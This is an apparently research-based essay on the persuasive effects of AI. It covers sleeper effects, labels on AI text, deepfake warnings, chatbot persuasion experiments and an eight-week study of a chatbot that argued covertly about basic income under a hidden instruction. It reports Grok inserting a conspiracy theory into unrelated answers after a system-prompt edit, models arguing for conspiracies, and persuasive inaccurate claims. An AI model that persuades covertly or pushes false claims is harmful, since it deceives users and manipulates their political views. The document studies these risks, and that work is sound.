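Hovland and Weiss explained their results by dissociation. A reader stores both the arguments and the reason to distrust them. Soon afterwards, thinking about the topic brings both to mind, and the distrust cancels the arguments' effect. Over the following weeks, the link between the arguments and the distrust weakens, until the reader recalls only the arguments when thinking about the topic. The reader could still name the source if asked, but doesn't think of it unprompted.

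If this account is right, reminding people of the source should restore their distrust. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of an untrustworthy speaker just before measuring their opinions a second time. Persuasion fell by 0.21 SD in this group and rose by 0.11 SD among people who got no reminder. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically reliable by itself.

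Pratkanis and colleagues instead proposed differential decay, which treats the message and the cue as two communications that push in opposite directions and fade at different speeds. Suppose an article moves readers by 0.32 SD and this influence halves every four weeks. A disclaimer at the end pushes them back by the same amount, but its influence halves every week.

| Weeks after reading | Push from the article | Push from the disclaimer | Net effect (SD) |
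| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.08 | −0.00 | 0.08 |

The article seems to have no effect on the first day, has its largest effect between the second and third weeks, and then fades like any other message. The disclaimer's position matters because, on this account, what people learn first stays with them longer than what they learn last. A disclaimer at the beginning would fade as slowly as the article or more slowly, so the net effect would never rise much above zero.

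In this example the disclaimer eventually stops protecting readers, but it never makes the article more persuasive than it would have been without one. The example also shows a limit of the product *r* × *d* × *s*. If *d* is zero on the first day, no value of *s* can describe what happens later, so researchers have to measure the later effect directly.

### Who shows the effect

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The typical data set had only 27 people in the group that received a discounting cue, and researchers measured opinions again an average of 18 days later.

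Across all the data sets, persuasion rose by 0.08 SD both among people who had received a discounting cue and among people who had received no message, so the message need not have caused the increase. Messages from credible sources lost 0.21 SD over the same period. On average, discounted messages kept their influence better than trusted ones but did not really gain any.

The average conceals large differences between conditions. The table gives the change in persuasion, in SD, among people who received a discounting cue.

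| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic of little consequence to the audience | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Topic of direct consequence to the audience | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Audience with low or moderate knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Audience with high knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Only the three largest figures differ reliably from zero. All three come from conditions where people had a good opportunity or reason to think about the message and learned only afterwards that they should distrust it. Petty and Cacioppo had predicted this in 1986. People have to absorb the arguments to be influenced by them later, and a cue that comes first may lead them to ignore the arguments or read them with suspicion.

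The ten data sets behind the 0.26 are less independent than they look, because they come from just three reports and seven of them are from the 1978 work by Gruder's group. But other experiments found similar results. David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul asked some readers of a car advertisement to imagine driving the car and to write down their thoughts about the arguments. Persuasion later rose by 0.59 SD in this group and fell by 0.26 SD among readers without these instructions. In the 1988 experiments, persuasion rose by 0.26 SD when people underlined the main points of a message and the cue came last, and by no more than 0.04 SD in any other combination.

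The sleeper effect therefore depends on attention. People who show it read the message carefully, then later lose a reason to doubt it without noticing the loss. This makes the effect poor support for the claim about millions of inattentive people, since someone who half-sees a suggested phrase while typing has taken in few arguments that could regain influence later. However, Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) have since described another kind of sleeper effect, in which weak messages gain influence, so strong arguments may not always be necessary.

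The kind of cue also seems to matter. Persuasion rose by 0.22 SD when the cue was a disclaimer saying that the message was wrong, but by only 0.02 SD when it was an untrustworthy source. Part of this gap arose because the disclaimers always came last. When an untrustworthy source also came last, the rise was 0.09 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. "Written by AI" describes a source, whereas "this video is fake" is closer to a disclaimer. A warning on a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video of something that never happened) is therefore more likely to produce a sleeper effect than a "written by AI" label.

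### Labels on AI-written text

A label can produce a sleeper effect only if it first makes the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI labels do this. They had GPT-4o write messages of about 100 words on four policies that Americans rarely discuss, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and corrected the factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans rated one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the policy again. Before participants read the message, the researchers told some that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

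Support rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, but it did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for policy, because most labelling proposals would leave human writing unmarked. The 95 percent confidence interval for this comparison runs from 1.73 points less persuasion with the label to 1.96 points more, which is hard to reconcile with the label removing over a fifth of the message's effect.

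The label came before the message, where it could act as a warning. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned beforehand were less persuaded, by roughly 0.37 SD. Since warnings can work in this position, the more likely explanation for the result is that these readers saw no reason to distrust an AI. The word "expert" may have added to their trust. A plainer or more sceptical label might have lowered persuasion, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Gallegos and colleagues note in the 2026 published version of their paper that even a small effect could matter across a large population.

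In a British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults a page that looked like a BBC News article about universal basic income. For half of them, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a 5-point scale than the others did and were less interested in learning about the policy, but they supported it just as much.

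This label was placed where a sleeper effect requires it and lowered trust, but it did not change opinions of the policy. Everyone in the experiment read an article, so the results cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to suppress.

Other researchers have found that labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited the arguments to an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reports that an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though less so when the arguments were strong. It also describes a study of 554 people in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy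 theories, and reduced it more when participants thought the chatbot was human.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, and people who say an argument is less persuasive may still change their minds as much after reading it. The evidence is also thin. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a systematic review of journalism research, found ten studies of AI disclosures. Researchers had often varied the stated author at the same time, which makes the effect of disclosure hard to isolate.

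Readers may also fail to take in the label. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with very short stories, 14 percent of participants could not recall who the label had named as the author, although they had seen it immediately before reading. Gallegos and colleagues had participants tick a box to confirm that they had read the message carefully. People who see a labelled post while scrolling have not agreed to take part in a study and will presumably miss the label more often. Someone who never noticed a discounting cue cannot later forget it, as the sleeper effect requires.

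### Warnings on deepfake videos

Warnings that a video is fake have a much larger immediate effect than labels on text. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

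In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 for the control version and 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning. It was 0.62 when people were told just before the video that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The warning removed about 60 percent of the video's effect. Of the people who received the warning, 47 percent still thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 86 percent of those who received no warning.

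Disbelief in the warning does not explain this. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 28 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment gave similar results with a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that the fictional setting may have contributed. Participants knew the case was invented, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

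*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with larger samples of 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Viewers who were warned about the video thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had seen no video did. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the damaging introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

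Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using the fake witness's account because they dislike a gap in their understanding of an event, and without that account they don't know who drove the car. The researchers also point out that their warning stayed on screen alone for at least five seconds, whereas real warnings are often easy to miss.

These warnings reduce persuasion enough to make a sleeper effect possible, but they all came before the video, and warnings given first have rarely produced one. On social media the warning often comes afterward, because a video can spread for days before a fact-checker identifies it as fake. Viewers who watched it closely and cared about the subject would then meet the conditions under which Kumkale and Albarracín found the largest delayed increases in persuasion.

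### Testing for a delayed effect

None of these experiments on AI labels and deepfake warnings measured opinions again days or weeks later. The closest evidence comes from research on warnings attached to fake news headlines. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found that belief in such headlines rose again within two weeks, even when people saw the warning before the headline. They point out that people may see a story again without its warning, for example when a friend sends it. AI-written text can also lose its label when somebody copies it.

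A proper test of labelled AI content would need a group that sees no message, a group that sees the message without a label, and groups that see the label before or after the message. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the message persuades anyone, and comparing the labelled groups with the unlabelled one shows whether the label suppresses that persuasion. If either answer is no, a sleeper effect cannot occur, and the researchers should strengthen the message or the label before running a follow-up weeks later.

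They would then measure opinions on the day and again after several weeks. Some participants should answer only at the later date, since people who have already stated an opinion may repeat it to stay consistent. Separate questions about the arguments and the label would show which of them people still remember. In the older research, 11 data sets recorded how many people still remembered the discounting cue, and the sleeper effect was weaker where more people did.

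*The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) follows part of this plan. Participants learned how credible a source was either early or late, then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, before the test. That delay may be long enough for a temporary association in memory to fade, but it shows little about what happens over the weeks between seeing a post and voting.

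The test would need far larger samples than past studies used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 250 people in each group. For a difference of 0.08, they need nearly 2,500. To cover incidental exposure, the test should also vary attention, with some participants reading the message closely and others seeing it while busy with another task. The older research predicts a delayed rise in persuasion among the close readers and little or none among the others.

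## Chatbots that argue openly

People who discuss politics with a chatbot have to read and answer its replies, so they give it the attention that incidental exposure lacks. Researchers have measured these conversations more thoroughly than any other form of AI persuasion. Their results provide realistic values of *d* and *s* to compare with the effects of a tilted writing tool or a search summary.

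### How far conversations move people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models and rated the statements again. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

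In the average condition, people who had these conversations moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. With an SD of 25 points, as in the carbon tax example, 9.4 points is about 0.38 SD. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the shift. The figures for the invented chatbot debate in the carbon tax example were only slightly too high, at a shift of 0.40 SD with half of it left after a month.

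Much of the effect does not require a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively. A short text can therefore have about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, at least on people paid to read it.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), studied voting intentions before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more likely they were to choose a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate rather than the rival.

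| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller. In the American experiment, for example, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the chatbot that supported her. Talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate also raised American participants' self-reported likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller effects in the United States fit the pattern in campaign advertising, where one more message does little for well-known candidates.

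### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included world championship debaters, who could win £1,000 bonuses and had researched the issues in advance. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, or about 0.56 SD if the SD is again 25 points.

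Some of the debaters later received coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their own results and saw what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write at roughly the same speed and length as the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
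| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

In the last experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence relative to a control conversation. The AI increased it by about 21 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing a vote or signing up for a monthly payment.

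Most of the influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments again after five to ten months. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. For opinions, *s* is therefore about 0.4 after one month and 0.15 after five to ten months, though these figures come from different experiments and models.

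### The number of claims

A chatbot's persuasiveness depends heavily on how many factual claims it makes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than both. Tailoring the conversation to what the model knew about a person added less than half a point.

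The researchers then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, using about 22 claims per conversation.

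The contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants thought the restricted AI argued less well and taught them less, and these two ratings fell almost twice as much as ratings of how enjoyable the AI was or how well it understood them. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference between the AI and the humans.

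However, the number of claims itself was never randomly assigned. The speed limit made messages shorter and slower as well as less informative, and the instruction to use facts may have changed their tone. Length is a less likely explanation, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Facts also seem to matter more in some campaigns than in others. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot arguing for Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on the share of people choosing him fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. They found no reliable drop for Carney or either Polish candidate.

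### Weighing the facts or counting them

People can receive many reasons from a chatbot without inspecting any of them. Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 exam experiment showed that nine arguments can sway people who judge by how many there are. Two recent accounts could suggest that chatbots persuade by the central route instead. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their 2025 results to the elaboration likelihood model's view that substantive information can be especially persuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes the process as giving people "reasons they can inspect", in contrast to manipulation.

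The 2026 paper leaves three explanations open. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or the number of claims may serve as a cue that the case is strong. Only the first two involve thinking about any of the content. Style may provide further cues. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two a human persuader wrote and used longer words, which may have made it seem more authoritative.

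Participants in the 2026 experiments caught very few false claims, although people who examine a case closely might be expected to catch some. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. However, a person in a chat window usually can't check a statistic. She may still think hard about what it would imply if true, which is central-route processing with a false premise.

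In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against it. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

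Conversations contained an average of 12.6 relevant, checkable claims without this instruction and 12.0 with it, though these averages cover both directions of argument. The proportion of plainly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies changed much more, falling from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. The small drop in the number of claims is unlikely to explain the instruction's effect, so people evidently responded to what the model told them. They may also have responded to its manner, because a model that has to defend a conspiracy theory truthfully probably sounds less confident.

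In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to think more by having them converse with a chatbot. Some 3,700 Americans received arguments from GPT-4 against their views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. They read a general message, read one tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation with the model. The conversation was either a debate or a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither kind of conversation reliably did better than the general message, and the interview, which supplied no new information, was often the weakest.

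This result counts against the idea that engaging people is enough to persuade them. It is less damaging to the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that extra thinking makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. People who think about an unwelcome proposal may come up with objections, and a short chat may not make them think harder than a message does. The debates and messages contained much the same arguments. This could explain why conversation added nothing here but increased persuasion in the British experiments, where a longer exchange let the model present more facts.

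People may also examine an AI's arguments less critically because they see no point in disputing them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance.

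Counterarguing is a form of elaboration in the elaboration likelihood model, so Tomaino's experiments suggest that some of the persuasion comes from people scrutinizing the message less. But people may think of objections that they don't bother to type. This reluctance to argue also cannot be the main reason AI beat the debaters, because participants in that contest did not know which partners were AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages arriving within a second may have had a similar effect by giving people less opportunity to think of objections.

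If so, the AI's influence should have faded faster than the humans', since attitudes that people form with less thought tend not to last as long. At the follow-up, the AI had kept 14 percent of its effect and the human persuaders had kept 5 percent. This is mild evidence for the central route, although the humans' remaining effect was too small to measure well.

Another experiment suggests that people respond to more than how relevant the reasons are. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model o3 try to persuade a simple program to choose one of three policies. The program changed its choice only if new information showed that another policy better fit the preferences the researchers had given it. When persuaders had to find out those preferences by asking, o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately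 well. But o3 was better than humans at persuading people. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade through rhetoric without working out what a particular listener knows and wants.

These experiments make it unlikely that people merely count claims, but they do not show that people weigh the claims carefully. None of them varied how much attention people paid. Argyle and colleagues came closest by varying the format, but a conversation and a message differ in other ways too. A direct test would repeat the 1984 exam experiment with a chatbot, varying the number and quality of its claims while some participants do a distracting task. If many weak claims persuaded distracted people as well as many strong ones, the number of claims would be acting as a cue. A similar effect might then occur when people skim an AI's answer to some other question.

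### Persuasion in ordinary answers

Chatbots also present reasons when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and topics that people wanted explained simply. They had five language models answer simulated users, who might ask for facts, vent or disagree. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasion techniques. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9 percent of the replies, compared with 22.6 percent of popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

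The near-universal result is largely due to a broad definition of persuasion. Encouragement counts as a technique, and it appeared in 53 percent of replies in mental health conversations. In one example, a chatbot tells a student who asks for help with depression that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. Poungpeth and colleagues classify this as "social proof", an appeal to what many other people do or experience, but it is also a reasonable thing to tell someone who feels alone.

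The audit shows that the models normally write in a style close to the informative, reasoned one used in the persuasion experiments. If that style persuades partly by acting as a cue, people are exposed to it whenever they ask a chatbot for advice, even when they only skim the answer. The audit did not measure whether any of the replies changed a reader's mind.

### Who has these conversations

Political campaigns have trouble getting voters to talk to a chatbot. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, companies train bots to sound like candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at a time. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported during the US midterm campaign that candidates were experimenting with AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI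 persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the CBS report, in which one campaign said that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted had replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

A texting campaign in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race had a similar result. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people on behalf of one candidate, and that just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9 percent, replied.

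These rates sharply reduce the average influence. If all of the 1.7 percent had a full conversation and moved by 0.56 SD, the effect in the contest with human experts, the average shift across everyone who got a text would be 0.017 × 0.56, or about 0.0095 SD. An ordinary campaign advertisement with an effect of 0.03 SD, as in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, would produce the same average shift if about a third of the same people watched it.

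Many of the other 98.3 percent presumably glanced at the text before ignoring it, which is incidental exposure. If the glance moved them by an average of 0.01 SD, it would add as much to the total as all the conversations did. It is not known whether a glance has even that small an effect.

Tadepalli concludes that experiments make persuasion easy by supplying the attention that a real campaign has to win. Simon likewise thinks it is easier to be persuasive than to get attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people, which a campaign still has to pay even though AI makes the arguments almost free.

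Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for these studies do not hold their beliefs very strongly. The 2025 experiments give some reason to doubt this, since participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot changed their views more than average, although they also had more room to change them.

His evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The effect of advertisements is little evidence of how persuasive AI conversations are. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and an error of that size could easily hide a one-point shift towards Republicans.

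The shortage of attention matters less when voters start the conversation themselves, because no campaign has to win their attention first. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude how to keep a Republican out of the Los Angeles mayor's office. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a challenger, Nithya Raman.

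A company that runs a popular chatbot could therefore influence many attentive people if it slanted the chatbot's answers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that power may go to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who can decide which positions their models argue for. Tadepalli's argument concerns AI that communicates opinions directly, and he expressly sets aside AI that controls what a platform recommends.

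Even so, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May 2026 planned to seek political information from a chatbot. The survey's organisers thought that a much larger share would encounter AI-written election information through Google searches.

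## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. The phrase belongs to a far-right conspiracy theory about a plot to wipe out white farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered the question, then added a paragraph about farm attacks. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a case in which Grok raised the same subject after a question about a baseball player's salary.

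xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". According to Newsday (2025), the company said that an employee had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy. The employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation and that users do not normally see. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Publication helps only if it is complete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for them was missing from the prompts it had published.

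Users noticed the May change within a day because it made Grok's replies absurd. With a more careful instruction, a chatbot would bring up a political subject only where it fitted, and far fewer people might notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such an instruction changes people's minds.

### The experiment

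Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot service they had built. It could search the web, talk aloud and import personal preferences from a user's previous chatbot, and it ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for ordinary tasks, such as planning trips and looking up economic data. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale during this time.

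They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of basic income. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

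The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever position the user had held before, so it made the case against basic income to 903 people and for it to 519. It was supposed to mention the policy briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs or taxes. Another model screened the replies and cut closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced.

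Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and many everyday questions about work and money lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment that their products might cause. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit organisation that has studied the effects of basic income.

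In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, had a short conversation inside the survey, and then answered the same questions again. The overt group talked about basic income, and the other two groups talked about autumn. To measure the covert effect, the researchers compared the covert group's answers from before this conversation with those of the other two groups combined, both of which had used an ordinary chatbot. To measure the overt effect, they compared the overt group's answers after the conversation with those of the ordinary-chatbot group that had talked about autumn.

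| | Eight weeks of covert mentions | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the side argued (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent confidence interval (SD) | about 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert mentions. The covert effect is so small that it is hard to be sure it exists. Velez and colleagues preregistered a test only for movement in the intended direction, and by that test the result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). A test for movement in either direction would put it right at the usual threshold. The interval for the change of one percentage point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide a close election.

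Eight weeks of covert mentions shifted opinions about as much as one of the campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested, though opinions on this topic should be easier to change. Weekly surveys over that period, which included only one of the three questions, showed no reliable effect at any point and no sign that the effect was growing.

### Reach and effect

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone in the covert group with everyone who had an ordinary chatbot, even though many people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. Researchers compare whole groups because participants were randomly assigned to them. Comparing only the people who encountered the arguments with those who didn't could mislead, because the first group had talked more about money and work and may also have differed in their politics.

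Forty percent of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, because their conversations seldom gave it a chance to. It raised the policy in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, compared with 23 to 30 percent when the researchers replayed real opening messages before the launch. After five weeks, it had mentioned the policy to only a third of the group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for all three groups. This raised the share to 60 percent by the end, which they estimate would otherwise have taken eleven more weeks.

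Other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer openings. About 1.8 percent of conversations concerned economic problems, and another 4.5 percent concerned everyday money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. This was a different form of the shortage of attention that Simon describes, because users gave the chatbot their attention but for other subjects.

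The effect on the people the chatbot did reach must be larger than the average for the whole group. To estimate it, Velez and colleagues divide the intention-to-treat effect by the extra share of people who met a covert argument because of the group they were in. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed nobody else's views, the whole average shift came from this 51 percent:

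0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Unrounded figures give 0.068 SD, with an interval from about zero to 0.136. At the end of the eight weeks, the reach *r* in the product *r* × *d* × *s* was 0.51 and the effect *d* was 0.068. The division assumes that conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income without taking its side had no influence. If those mentions changed anyone's views, 0.068 is slightly too high.

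Rarity explains only part of the gap, because covert persuasion had less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation even among the people it reached.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who saw more covert arguments changed their views more. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction and predicted how often the chatbot would find an opening to argue. They used this prediction rather than a count of the arguments because people who often talk about money would have seen more of them. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger.

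The researchers take this as a sign that the mentions did little even for people who received them, but the test was too weak to show that. Across the covert group, an average of about 1.2 persuasive conversations produced a shift of 0.034 SD, or roughly 0.028 SD per conversation. If each conversation worked equally well, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The margin of error on the effect is about that large for the whole sample and larger for a third of it, so the test could easily have missed a benefit from repetition.

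### Why the overt conversation worked better

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could not influence people much without persuading them openly. Their main comparison cannot establish this, because the two treatments differed in much more than openness.

The overt conversation was longer. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage over expert debaters to the amount of information it supplied, which would make the longer treatment more persuasive whether it was overt or covert. If persuasion were proportional to length, 54 words would produce a shift of 0.36 × 54 ÷ 212, or about 0.09 SD, which is well within the interval around 0.068.

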